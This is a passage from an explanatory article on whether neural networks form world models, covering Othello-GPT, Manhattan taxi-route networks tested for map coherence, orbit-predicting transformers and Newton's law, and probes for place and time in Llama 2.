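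One reply is that a network can use local rules and still represent the board. The rules describe how it computes the state of each square, and the interventions show that it uses that state to predict moves. Changing one square in the network's representation correctly changed which moves it predicted as legal, which would be hard to explain if each rule worked from the list of moves alone.

Another reply is that a transformer's design prevents it from taking the board after move 20 and updating it to get the board after move 21. The finished board appears only in the middle or later layers, and the early layers cannot use what later layers computed for previous moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that repeated updating of this kind would need as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. It therefore has to compute many flips in parallel, and a large collection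 of partial rules may be a sensible way to do that. This explains the disorder, but a collection of partial rules can still have gaps.

Signs of such gaps appear late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board became readable. They suggest that it uses simpler rules at this stage, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions correctly, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. Garg found that predictions were also less reliable just after a player had missed a turn, which the list of moves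 does not mark. The top prediction was legal 98.67% of the time in these positions, compared with 99.94% overall.

The choice of training games matters even more. Cao and colleagues describe a test by Keyon Vafa and others of the two versions of Othello-GPT. Different openings can lead to the same board, and a network that tracks the board should then predict the same moves. The version trained on random games did so, but the version trained on expert games accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of the expert-trained version's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. Expert games cover only a narrow range of positions, so shortcuts that fail outside that range cause few errors during training. Only the version trained on random games behaved coherently, even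 though both versions have the same design and a nonlinear probe could read at least 90% of the squares from each.

### Does the board carry over to other rules and other models?

If Othello-GPT had only a collection of rules for one game, we might expect a network that learned two games to keep a separate collection for each. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tests this with networks trained on pairs of related games. In one variant, only the outermost trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

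The networks used one representation of the board across the games. Editing the represented board in a variant worked almost as well with directions that a probe had found for ordinary Othello as with the variant's own directions. When the names of the squares were scrambled, the similarity between the two sets of directions was only 0.03, but it rose to 0.98 after a single rotation of the whole set. Random directions treated in the same way reached 0.68. The network had therefore learned the structure of the board independently of what the squares were called.

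A small circuit in the middle layers selected which game's rules the network used. Chawla and colleagues gave the network openings legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant where only the outermost discs flip, then looked at moves legal in just one of the two games. Before any intervention, 48% of the network's probability on these moves went to those legal only in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit one way raised this share to 68%, and pushing it the other way cut it to 1%.

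With the disappearing-disc variant, the network largely dropped the less likely of two possible boards. Long sequences that fit both games are extremely rare in the variant, so such a sequence almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. For these sequences, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with about 67%. Dropping the variant's board makes the network's predictions almost no worse, but it would matter if a sequence did come from the variant.

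The result also holds for other network designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each made an illegal prediction less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row, so accuracy on the next move alone overstates their ability.

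Yuan and Søgaard also compared models pretrained on ordinary text with models that started from scratch. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal predictions 74.4% of the time with pretraining and 49.2% without it. Mistral showed the opposite pattern, at 33.8% with pretraining and 48.2% without it. In most cases, pretraining did not help models learn Othello. This counts against the simple expectation that a world model learned from text will speed up learning in a new domain, although bare names of squares give a model very little to relate to what it learned from text.

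Similar representations turn up in other games. In 2021, before the Othello work, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess games and found that it predicted legal moves with high accuracy, but they did not look for a board inside it. Later researchers read the board from the activations of chess-playing networks and changed the next move by editing that representation. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a Sudoku network whose representation is organised by the groups of cells to which the rules apply, rather than by individual cells. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, a researcher who looked only for the most obvious description of the board could have missed it.

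### Keeping track of objects in stories

All these networks learned from games with exact rules, and most were trained on nothing else. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tests whether language models can also track changes in ordinary prose, using short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Sophia puts a key into a basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then glances out of the window. The question is where the key is now. The hardest stories involve four objects and four containers.

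Forty-eight people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When they had to name the place themselves, they were right 75.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest ones they saw. When they chose between two answers, they averaged 79.3%. A language model was counted as choosing correctly if it gave the correct continuation of the story a higher probability than an incorrect one.

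On this second task, accuracy in the Pythia family of models rose steadily from 53.5% with 70 million parameters, barely above chance, to 89.6% with 12 billion. It reached the human level at 410 million, which is tiny by current standards. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no mistakes at any level of difficulty. Replacing the objects with invented words, such as "kel" for "key", or with absurd objects, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not just relying on associations such as keys tending to be in boxes.

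Earlier tests suggested that this ability requires far larger models with extensive training on code. Those tests used long lists of instructions about numbered boxes, and Drożdż and Heilbron suspect that this format made the tests harder. They cannot rule out that training on code helps, because the smaller models' training data also contained some code.

The comparison with humans needs care because the people were reading against the clock, while a transformer can draw on every word of the story when it answers. The stories also state every move an object makes, so a model could find the last sentence about the object's move and copy the destination. That shortcut would not work in Othello, where a disc can change colour without any mention of its square. The stories would be a stricter test if Sophia sometimes carried the whole basket to another room, because the reader would then have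 to infer that the photo had moved too. As they stand, the stories show that small language models track explicit changes in ordinary prose, but they are weaker evidence that the models form a connected model of the scene.

### General-purpose models at the board

In 2025, critics of language models often pointed to chess games in which chatbots lost track of the position and made illegal moves. The models could state the rules correctly, so the games seemed to show that a model could describe a world without being able to keep track of it. Developers have since replaced those models, so the games are not evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

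A well-played game from the standard starting position would not settle the question either, because openings appear so often in print that a model can reproduce them from memory. Unusual positions are more informative, for the same reason that unreachable boards were in the Othello experiment. To play well from one, a model has to work out where the pieces are and use that information to choose a move.

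Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that a model can have one of these two abilities without the other. They arranged the names of fruits on a grid, such as a four-by-four one, but showed the model only a list of the fruits along a random walk of 48 to 80 steps. The model then saw a few pairs of fruits that lay two steps apart in one direction, and had to apply the same two-step move to another fruit.

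The models often failed, although a probe could read from their activations which fruits were neighbours. Accuracy rose when the prompt also contained worked examples from other grids with different arrangements of fruits. The probe read the grid equally well with and without these examples, so the examples had not improved the models' internal map. Removing this map from the activations hurt performance more when the examples were present, which suggests that the models were relying on it more. Similar worked examples also improved general-purpose models' performance on Othello. A model that makes an illegal move may therefore still have the position in its activations but fail to use it.

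## New York taxi routes: testing the map behind correct directions

Researchers can also test coherence from behaviour alone. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised two such tests and applied them to networks that give driving directions in Manhattan. Their street map has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way road separately. Each route is a sequence of tokens made up of the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on three sets of routes.

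| Training routes | How the researchers made them | Number of routes | Tokens | Network's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Shortest route between the two ends of a real taxi ride | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million |
| Noisy | The same, after random "traffic" lengthened the streets | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random | A random legal turn at every junction | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

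All three networks did well by the usual measures. On trips absent from training, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current junction with 91% accuracy for the network trained on shortest routes, 92% for the one trained on noisy routes and 99% for the one trained on random routes, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

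### Two tests of coherence

A high share of legal moves can be poor evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Their tests rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed set of states and a rule for how each token moves it from one state to another. According to the theorem, two sequences s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state of the smallest possible machine exactly when, for every continuation x,

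s₁x is legal ⇔ s₂x is legal

For the taxi routes, a state is a current junction together with a destination, which gives about 21 million states. A grid of four junctions is enough to show how the tests work. Suppose all its streets are two-way, but no street connects the two southern junctions:

| Junction | Corner | Legal turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | northwest | east to B, south to C |
| B | northeast | west to A, south to D |
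| C | southwest | north to A |
| D | southeast | north to B |

The *compression* test uses two routes that end at the same junction. For example, a car can leave junction A and return to it by going east and then west, or south and then north. A coherent network must allow the same continuations after both routes. Vafa and colleagues had the network generate 30 continuations after one route, then checked whether it would also allow them after the other. Networks give every token some probability, so they counted a turn as allowed if its probability was above 1%. The pair scored 0 if any turn in the 30 continuations was disallowed, and 1 otherwise.

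The *distinction* test uses routes that end in different states. From A, "south" leads to C and "east, south" leads to D. North is the only legal turn at both C and D, so a network that confused the two would still predict the next turn correctly. The difference appears one turn later, because "north, east" is legal from C but not from D. Among continuations of up to three turns, this is the shortest that separates C from D, and every longer one that separates them begins with it.

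Distinction is scored by recall and precision. Recall is the share of true separating continuations that the network allows after the first route but not the second. Precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that are correct. If the network separated C from D by "north, east" but also by "north, south", which is legal from both, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.5.

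| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random routes almost always distinguished different states, but in half of the compression tests it treated two routes to the same state differently. Its compression score was 1.00 when the researchers checked only the next turn, so the inconsistencies appeared only in continuations longer than one turn.

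The results depend on the 1% threshold, but no other threshold removes the problem. Lowering the threshold to one in a million raised this network's compression score to 0.99 but reduced its distinction recall to 0.11, because the network then accepted almost any continuation. The low recall of the other two networks is harder to interpret. Their training rewarded efficient routes, so they may reject a legal but roundabout continuation even if they represent its streets correctly.

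### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the networks' directions implied. They kept the real junctions and followed 6,400 generated routes. Whenever a route took a street that does not exist, their algorithm added the street that allowed the largest number of the following turns. For the network trained on random routes, the resulting map contained streets labelled "northwest" that run east, and many that would need flyovers above other roads. As a control, the researchers inserted random wrong turns into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so isolated errors do not explain the impossible streets.

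The practical consequences appear when the network has to handle detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Probability of a detour at each turn | Shortest | Noisy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
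| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes average about 38 turns, so at a detour probability of 1%, only about a third of trips would include a detour. Nearly a third of trips failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made the network trained on shortest routes fail. The network trained on random routes was far more robust. Even when the researchers made each detour the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, 93% of its routes were valid at a detour probability of 50%, and 51% at 75%.

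### Why random routes gave a better map

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that random data include the full range of possible moves, even bad ones that an expert would avoid. Shortest-route data rarely include what happens after a wrong turn. A network trained on them can reduce its prediction error by learning which turns usually lead towards a destination, and it gains little from learning the streets that efficient drivers avoid. On a random route, any legal turn may come next, so the network has to learn which turns are legal at each junction. The two Othello networks differed in the same way, with a compression score of 0.98 after training on random games and 0.00 after training on championship games.

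The random set was also by far the largest, with 39 times as many tokens as the set of shortest routes, but size alone cannot explain the result. The network trained on noisy routes had the same number of parameters as the one trained on random routes, and it processed more tokens in training, 8.4 billion over five passes through its data against 4.7 billion. It still had the lowest compression score of the three.

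Changing the training objective helped much less than changing the routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the shortest routes to predict up to eight tokens ahead, and added a penalty when those predictions differed from the network's later activations. Compression rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, and success with 1% detours rose only from 69% to 73%.

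### A correct map with an unreliable position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network trained on random routes and concluded that the impossible streets came mostly from the network misidentifying corners, rather than from an incoherent map. Even a driver with a perfect map can take impossible turns after mistaking one corner for another.

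The researchers averaged the network's activations over many visits to each junction, which gave each junction a characteristic direction in activation space. By comparing new activations with these directions, they could identify 99.6% of junctions correctly on at least 90% of visits. They then trained a probe for each compass direction to predict which junction a turn that way would lead to. The probes were right for 89.2% of legal turns from junctions left out of their training, so the activations also carried information about how the streets connect.

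To test whether the network used this map, Beckmann and colleagues changed its represented position. If the car was at junction X, they subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the one for another junction, T:

h′ = h + αu_T − βu_X

Here u_X and u_T are the directions for the two junctions, and α and β set the strength of the edit. Both junctions were one turn from the destination, but in different compass directions. After the edit, the network gave the correct turn from T in 93% of 200 such cases. It did so in 8% of cases when the researchers used directions for random junctions, and never without an edit.

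A separate part of the activations tracked the compass bearing of the destination. Removing that part left more than 99% of turns legal, but reduced how often the network reached the most distant destinations from 94% to 23%. The network therefore relies on different representations to stay on the streets and to head for the destination.

The errors came from the way the network stores its position. It represents each of some 4,500 junctions as a direction, and these directions lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true junction is weak, signals for others can interfere and make an illegal turn look legal. This happened mainly on long trips. Training routes typically began 9 turns from their destination, but the trips used to reconstruct the map began 32 turns away. Points at least 60 turns into a trip and at least 20 from its end made up 0.1% of the training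 data and 5.4% of the test, but they produced 57% of the illegal turns.

The same problem affected the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the network placed both routes at the correct shared junction in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors arose later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to 4 turns away to 0.17 for those more than 60 turns away. A low compression score therefore does not by itself show that a network has failed to place two routes at the same junction.

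A final experiment strengthened the signal for the true junction after every turn. This raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on the hardest detour test from 63% to 72%. These gains support the proposed explanation, but the network still failed that test 28% of the time. The control with random wrong turns does not contradict the explanation, because a network that has lost its position makes systematic rather than isolated errors.

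This defence applies only to the network trained on random routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify just 12.7% of junctions in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy routes. Their probes for street connections were right 23.5% of the time in the first network and 12.2% in the second. Both networks did represent the bearing of the destination, which helps to explain how they could give good directions despite their poor maps.

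These low figures seem to conflict with the original probe's 91% accuracy. In a separate experiment on the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe that read the junction with 92% accuracy. When they edited the activations along the probe's directions, the network made the correct turn only 20.5% of the time. The probe could read the location, but mostly not in a form that the network used to choose its turns.

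Longer training makes the position more reliable. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a narrower network on the random routes for six passes instead of one. With 75% random detours, it produced valid routes 85% of the time. A second version, which also learned to predict its own next activations, reached 95%. Compression hardly changed, though. The two networks scored 0.52 and 0.56 when Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test on them.

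### Do the results apply to general-purpose models?

The taxi networks are small by current standards and learned only from strings of compass directions. A general-purpose model also learns from addresses, guidebooks and descriptions of the same streets, and could use one source to correct errors from another. Its map could therefore be much more coherent than theirs, and their scores cannot show whether it is. The effect of the training routes is more likely to carry over, but it is unclear whether ordinary text would make the map more or less coherent. Such text is far more varied than taxi routes, but it resembles the shortest routes in that people seldom write down aimless routes.

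Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements left only one possible arrangement. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a new statement after one set and rejected the same statement after the other. Its compression score was 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. Broad training on text had not made these models coherent even in this small domain, although all of them date from 2024 or earlier and much stronger models have replaced them.

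Later route-finding tests measure whether routes are correct, not whether the map behind them is coherent. *TurnBack* (2025) asked eleven language models to reverse routes. The reversed routes led back to the starting point only 6% of the time for GPT-4o and 12% for o3. Both models are now outdated.

*TransitLM* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 1,000 public transport trips in four Chinese cities. Every station connected to the next in 75.5% of routes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60.5% from GPT-5.4-pro, 48.1% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.0% from Qwen3.6-Plus. Some failures may reflect missing facts, since the network has more than 120,000 stations and many are probably obscure bus stops.

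Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a much smaller language model, on nearly 13 million route-planning records. Without access to a map, it produced connected routes for 97% of trips, and 71% of its routes matched the one the traveller had chosen. This shows that language models can learn a large transport network from examples. But the taxi model trained on shortest routes also gave valid directions 99% of the time, and it failed as soon as it had to leave its planned route. Closing a few stations and asking for new routes would better test whether the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B has a coherent map.

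## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction and the law of gravity

Planetary motion is a good test of abstraction because one short formula covers every planet around every star. A street map is a list of separate facts, so knowing one corner of Manhattan helps little with the next.

Scientists reached that formula in two steps during the 17th century. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that an orbit four times as wide takes eight times as long. His laws predict positions very well but apply only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of force:

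F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The same law explains the tides and the path of a cannonball. "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks," Keyon Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025).

### Testing how a network extrapolates

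For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and three co-authors simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They recorded the planets' positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the others. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The researchers divided this range into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and gave every bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

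Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Compared with a forecast in which the planet stays put, the model's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

Such accuracy is compatible with either Kepler's laws or Newton's, so the researchers examined how the network extrapolates. Any learner that has only a few examples must guess how the pattern continues, and its tendency to guess one way rather than another is its *inductive bias*. A network with a Newtonian model should base its guesses on the Newtonian state of the system, which consists of the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses. The *inductive bias probe* tests this in five steps:

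1. Invent a small task whose answer depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of the six numbers that describe it.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 examples of this task.
3. Record the copy's answers for inputs that were not among the examples.
4. Repeat this with 100 different tasks, starting from a fresh copy each time.
5. For each pair of inputs, measure how closely the answers agree across all the copies.

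In its simplest form, the agreement between inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = − average over tasks of (m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ))²

where m(x) is a copy's answer for x. The value is zero if every copy gives both inputs the same answer, and it becomes more negative as the answers diverge. Suppose two planets have reached nearly the same state by different routes. A Newtonian network should give them similar answers on every task, even though it has never encountered these tasks before. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state directly.

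The transformer's pattern of agreement was far from the oracle's. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The researchers also applied the probe to Othello, using tasks that randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.70 for treating move sequences alike when they led to the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The second score fell to 0.46 when the different boards allowed the same next moves. The network apparently extrapolated partly from the list of legal moves, which is what its training had rewarded.

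A network with a low score can still have learned something reusable. When the researchers trained transformers to identify which player had more discs, one already trained to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

### A different law for every sample

The researchers then trained the orbit network to predict the force itself. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the other points. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied.

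The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), in which the force rises and falls repeatedly as the planet moves away. A second network, trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ. The table shows how the force changes under three of these laws when the distance doubles.

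| Change in distance | Newton's law | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | m₁/eʳ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | × 0.25 | × 1 | × 0.37 |
| From 10 to 20 | × 0.25 | × 1 | × 0.00005 |

Each formula alone is weak evidence, because symbolic regression returns its best fit even when the numbers are mostly noise. The differences among the formulas and the absence of 1/r² from all of them are stronger evidence. The same program recovered Newton's law from the oracle's outputs in all five samples.

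The comparison with the oracle is not quite fair, because heavy and light planets follow practically the same orbit but experience different forces, so a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The failure of the network trained on pairs of bodies answers the objection better, because when two bodies of similar mass circle each other, their positions reveal both masses.

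Three general-purpose models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given a smaller test. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law appears in many texts, so these models probably could state it but did not recognise that it applied here. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

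### How bins break up space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to representing positions as bins, each with its own token. Bins 4,200 and 4,201 are neighbours in space, but in an untrained network their tokens are no more related than any other two. The network has to learn the order of all 7,000 bins from how their tokens occur in orbits.

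The network had learned this order only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe on the published network to read each bin's coordinate from the list of numbers that represents its token, with an R² of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, the circle broke into four fuzzy clouds. The network's representation roughly captured which quarter of the circle a planet was in, but not where in that quarter. It is hard for a network to compute 1/r² if it cannot reliably recover the distance r.

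In small experiments with one-dimensional waves, the quality of the map followed a simple rule:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall from a perfect map about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. With 7,000 bins, the gains from more data eventually slowed. Cutting the number of bins to 128 improved the map dramatically, but it also makes every position much coarser.

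The alternative is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and his co-authors had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain why: each prediction becomes an input for the next, so small errors build up until the simulated planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Bins suppress some of these errors by rounding them off. The researchers therefore added random noise to the positions in the network's input during training, but still required it to predict the true next position:

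L = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here f is the network, each ε is a random displacement and σ sets the size of the noise. The network learns to recover from imperfect inputs like the ones it later generates for itself. With well-chosen noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size tested.

This evidence supports the view that encoding matters, but it does not prove that the bins caused the original failure. The probe tested only whether the map was present in linear form, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could have stored it another way. The network's accurate forecasts suggest that later layers contained much more information about the bins' positions.

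Encoding causes similar problems in other systems. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared models that learned to control simple machines, such as a pendulum, from either the exact physical state or images. The image-based models predicted motion less accurately and estimated velocity especially poorly, although the physics was the same.

### Why a long history favours ellipses

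Context length, the number of past positions available to the network, determined whether it learned Newton's law. Better coordinates alone were not enough. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths, then used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse. The table gives the R² of the best probes.

| Past positions | Force | Ellipse |
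|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason lies in how each method uses the past. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position as approximately

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − GM Δt² rᵢ / ‖rᵢ‖³

where M is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the star. A network that receives only two positions can get the straight line by simple arithmetic, so its main task is to compute the bend, which is the effect of the force. Two positions also determine the ellipse if the star's mass is known, but working it out that way is much more roundabout.

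With 100 positions, the ellipse becomes the better method. Three numbers (size, elongation and orientation) determine an ellipse with the star at its focus, and every past position helps to estimate them. If each position has an independent error of size σ, averaging over 100 of them reduces the error to roughly σ/10. The straight-line calculation, 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁, instead magnifies the error to √5 σ, or about 2.2σ. Each step starts from the previous result, so the errors accumulate. In the experiments, networks with longer contexts made more accurate forecasts.

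The force reading of 0.999 is weaker evidence of a Newtonian model than it seems. Rearranging the formula shows that the force is approximately a weighted sum of the network's two input positions and its output position. A linear probe could therefore find the force in almost any network that takes two positions, predicts well and retains its inputs. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing the represented force changed the forecast. They also did not fine-tune their networks to output forces, so nobody knows whether these networks would have passed the test that the original network failed.

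Their dataset was also simpler because every star had the same mass, whereas in the original simulation the masses ranged from half to five times the Sun's. When the mass varies, two positions are not enough to determine how strongly the star pulls, and the network needs at least a third. The two-position limit that produced force-like representations would therefore prevent accurate prediction on the original data.

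### Prediction, encoding and built-in answers

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a network that fits ellipses still has a world model, though a Keplerian one. He points out that people can predict where a ball will land without knowing any equations, and that several models may suit the same task equally well. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) supports treating Kepler's model as an abstraction. A smooth curve through the recorded positions of Mars only summarises them, while a model with a few adjustable numbers explains them as consequences of one geometric arrangement.

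Networks can also capture regularities that hold across orbits. The model in *JEPA-Anything* (2026) learned from simulated positions and velocities, and its internal frequencies matched Kepler's third law, which relates an orbit's size to its period. The fitted exponent was −1.4991, compared with the true value of −1.5.

This defence applies only partly to the original network. Liu and colleagues found ellipses in their own networks, which used continuous coordinates, but did not show that the original network, which used 7,000 bins, had them. A Keplerian model also does not answer the main criticism, because it is an abstraction about orbits that provides no law of force for other problems.

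The original network could have predicted its training orbits perfectly without learning Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another and computed each path from Kepler's equation, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where fitting ellipses fails but Newton's laws still apply. Similarly, the taxi networks learned a usable street map only when their training routes went beyond those an efficient driver would take.

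Both proposed explanations therefore have some support. The bins made distances hard to recover, but removing them led to Kepler's model. Training a network to predict the next position does not rule out Newton's law, since all of these networks were trained that way, but it does not favour the law when ellipses predict equally well or better.

The successful fixes also differ in how much physics they build in. Continuous coordinates add only the assumption that nearby numbers stand for nearby places, and training with noise is useful for many kinds of prediction. Liu and colleagues say that such assumptions need not contain much knowledge of the law. This is fair for the first two fixes, but limiting the context to two positions supplies a central principle of Newtonian mechanics, that the present position and velocity determine what happens next. The network still has to learn how the pull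 depends on distance. A researcher studying an unknown system would not know to impose this limit, and choosing the context length by forecast accuracy would lead to the Keplerian network instead.

Other methods have more structure built in. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, contrasts sequence models with a network designed around bodies and the forces between pairs of them, from which researchers recovered the law of gravity. The review concludes that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence". *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) used a specialised law-finding method to recover the inverse-square law from the orbits of 308 asteroids, and the law also held for 31 asteroids set aside for testing. Orbits therefore contain enough information to find the law, at least with a method that searches for compact equations.

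### A later test with the same bins

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) partially replicated the experiment in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 bins and used a transformer of nearly the same size, but trained it on only 100,000 systems with one planet each. They then fine-tuned it on 25 force values for each of 16 orbits and scored the direction of the forces it predicted at other points. A score of 1 means that the predicted force points in the right direction, and 0 means that it is at right angles to the true force. The plain network averaged 0.34, which corresponds to an error of about 70 degrees, even though the true force always points straight at the star.

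Changing the encoding helped, but not enough. The best of nine versions used positions relative to the star and an additional training objective based on how the network's activations change over time. It scored 0.54, equivalent to an error of about 57 degrees in the direction of the force. That result comes from a single pretrained network. The stars in the test were also much heavier than those in training, though the direction of the force does not depend on mass.

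*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning a network can corrupt the physics it has learned, and recommends linear probes, which leave the network unchanged. Christou and colleagues tried such probes on four of their improved versions. The probes predicted acceleration barely better than always answering zero, with an error about 99% as large. Damage from fine-tuning therefore cannot explain why they could not recover a force from these networks.

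In another experiment, they also trained the network to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Across five training runs, this cut the average squared error of the forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 AU². It did not improve the networks' predictions of the force's direction, which scored 0.29 after fine-tuning on forces, with or without the extra training.

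## Places and facts: whether separate pieces of text combine into one picture

A general-purpose language model learns from millions of documents that rarely refer to one another. One document might mention that Lyon is two hours from Paris by train, another that it lies on the Rhône, and a third that Geneva is nearby. If the model has an integrated picture of the region, that picture should combine all three facts.

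### A map in the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models encode where places are. They gave the models nearly 40,000 place names from around the world, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. They repeated this for places in the United States and New York City, and for three sets of dates. The table shows the results for the largest model (70 billion parameters).

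| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 |
| Year in which a historical figure died | 0.835 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.885 |
| Publication date of a news headline | 0.746 |

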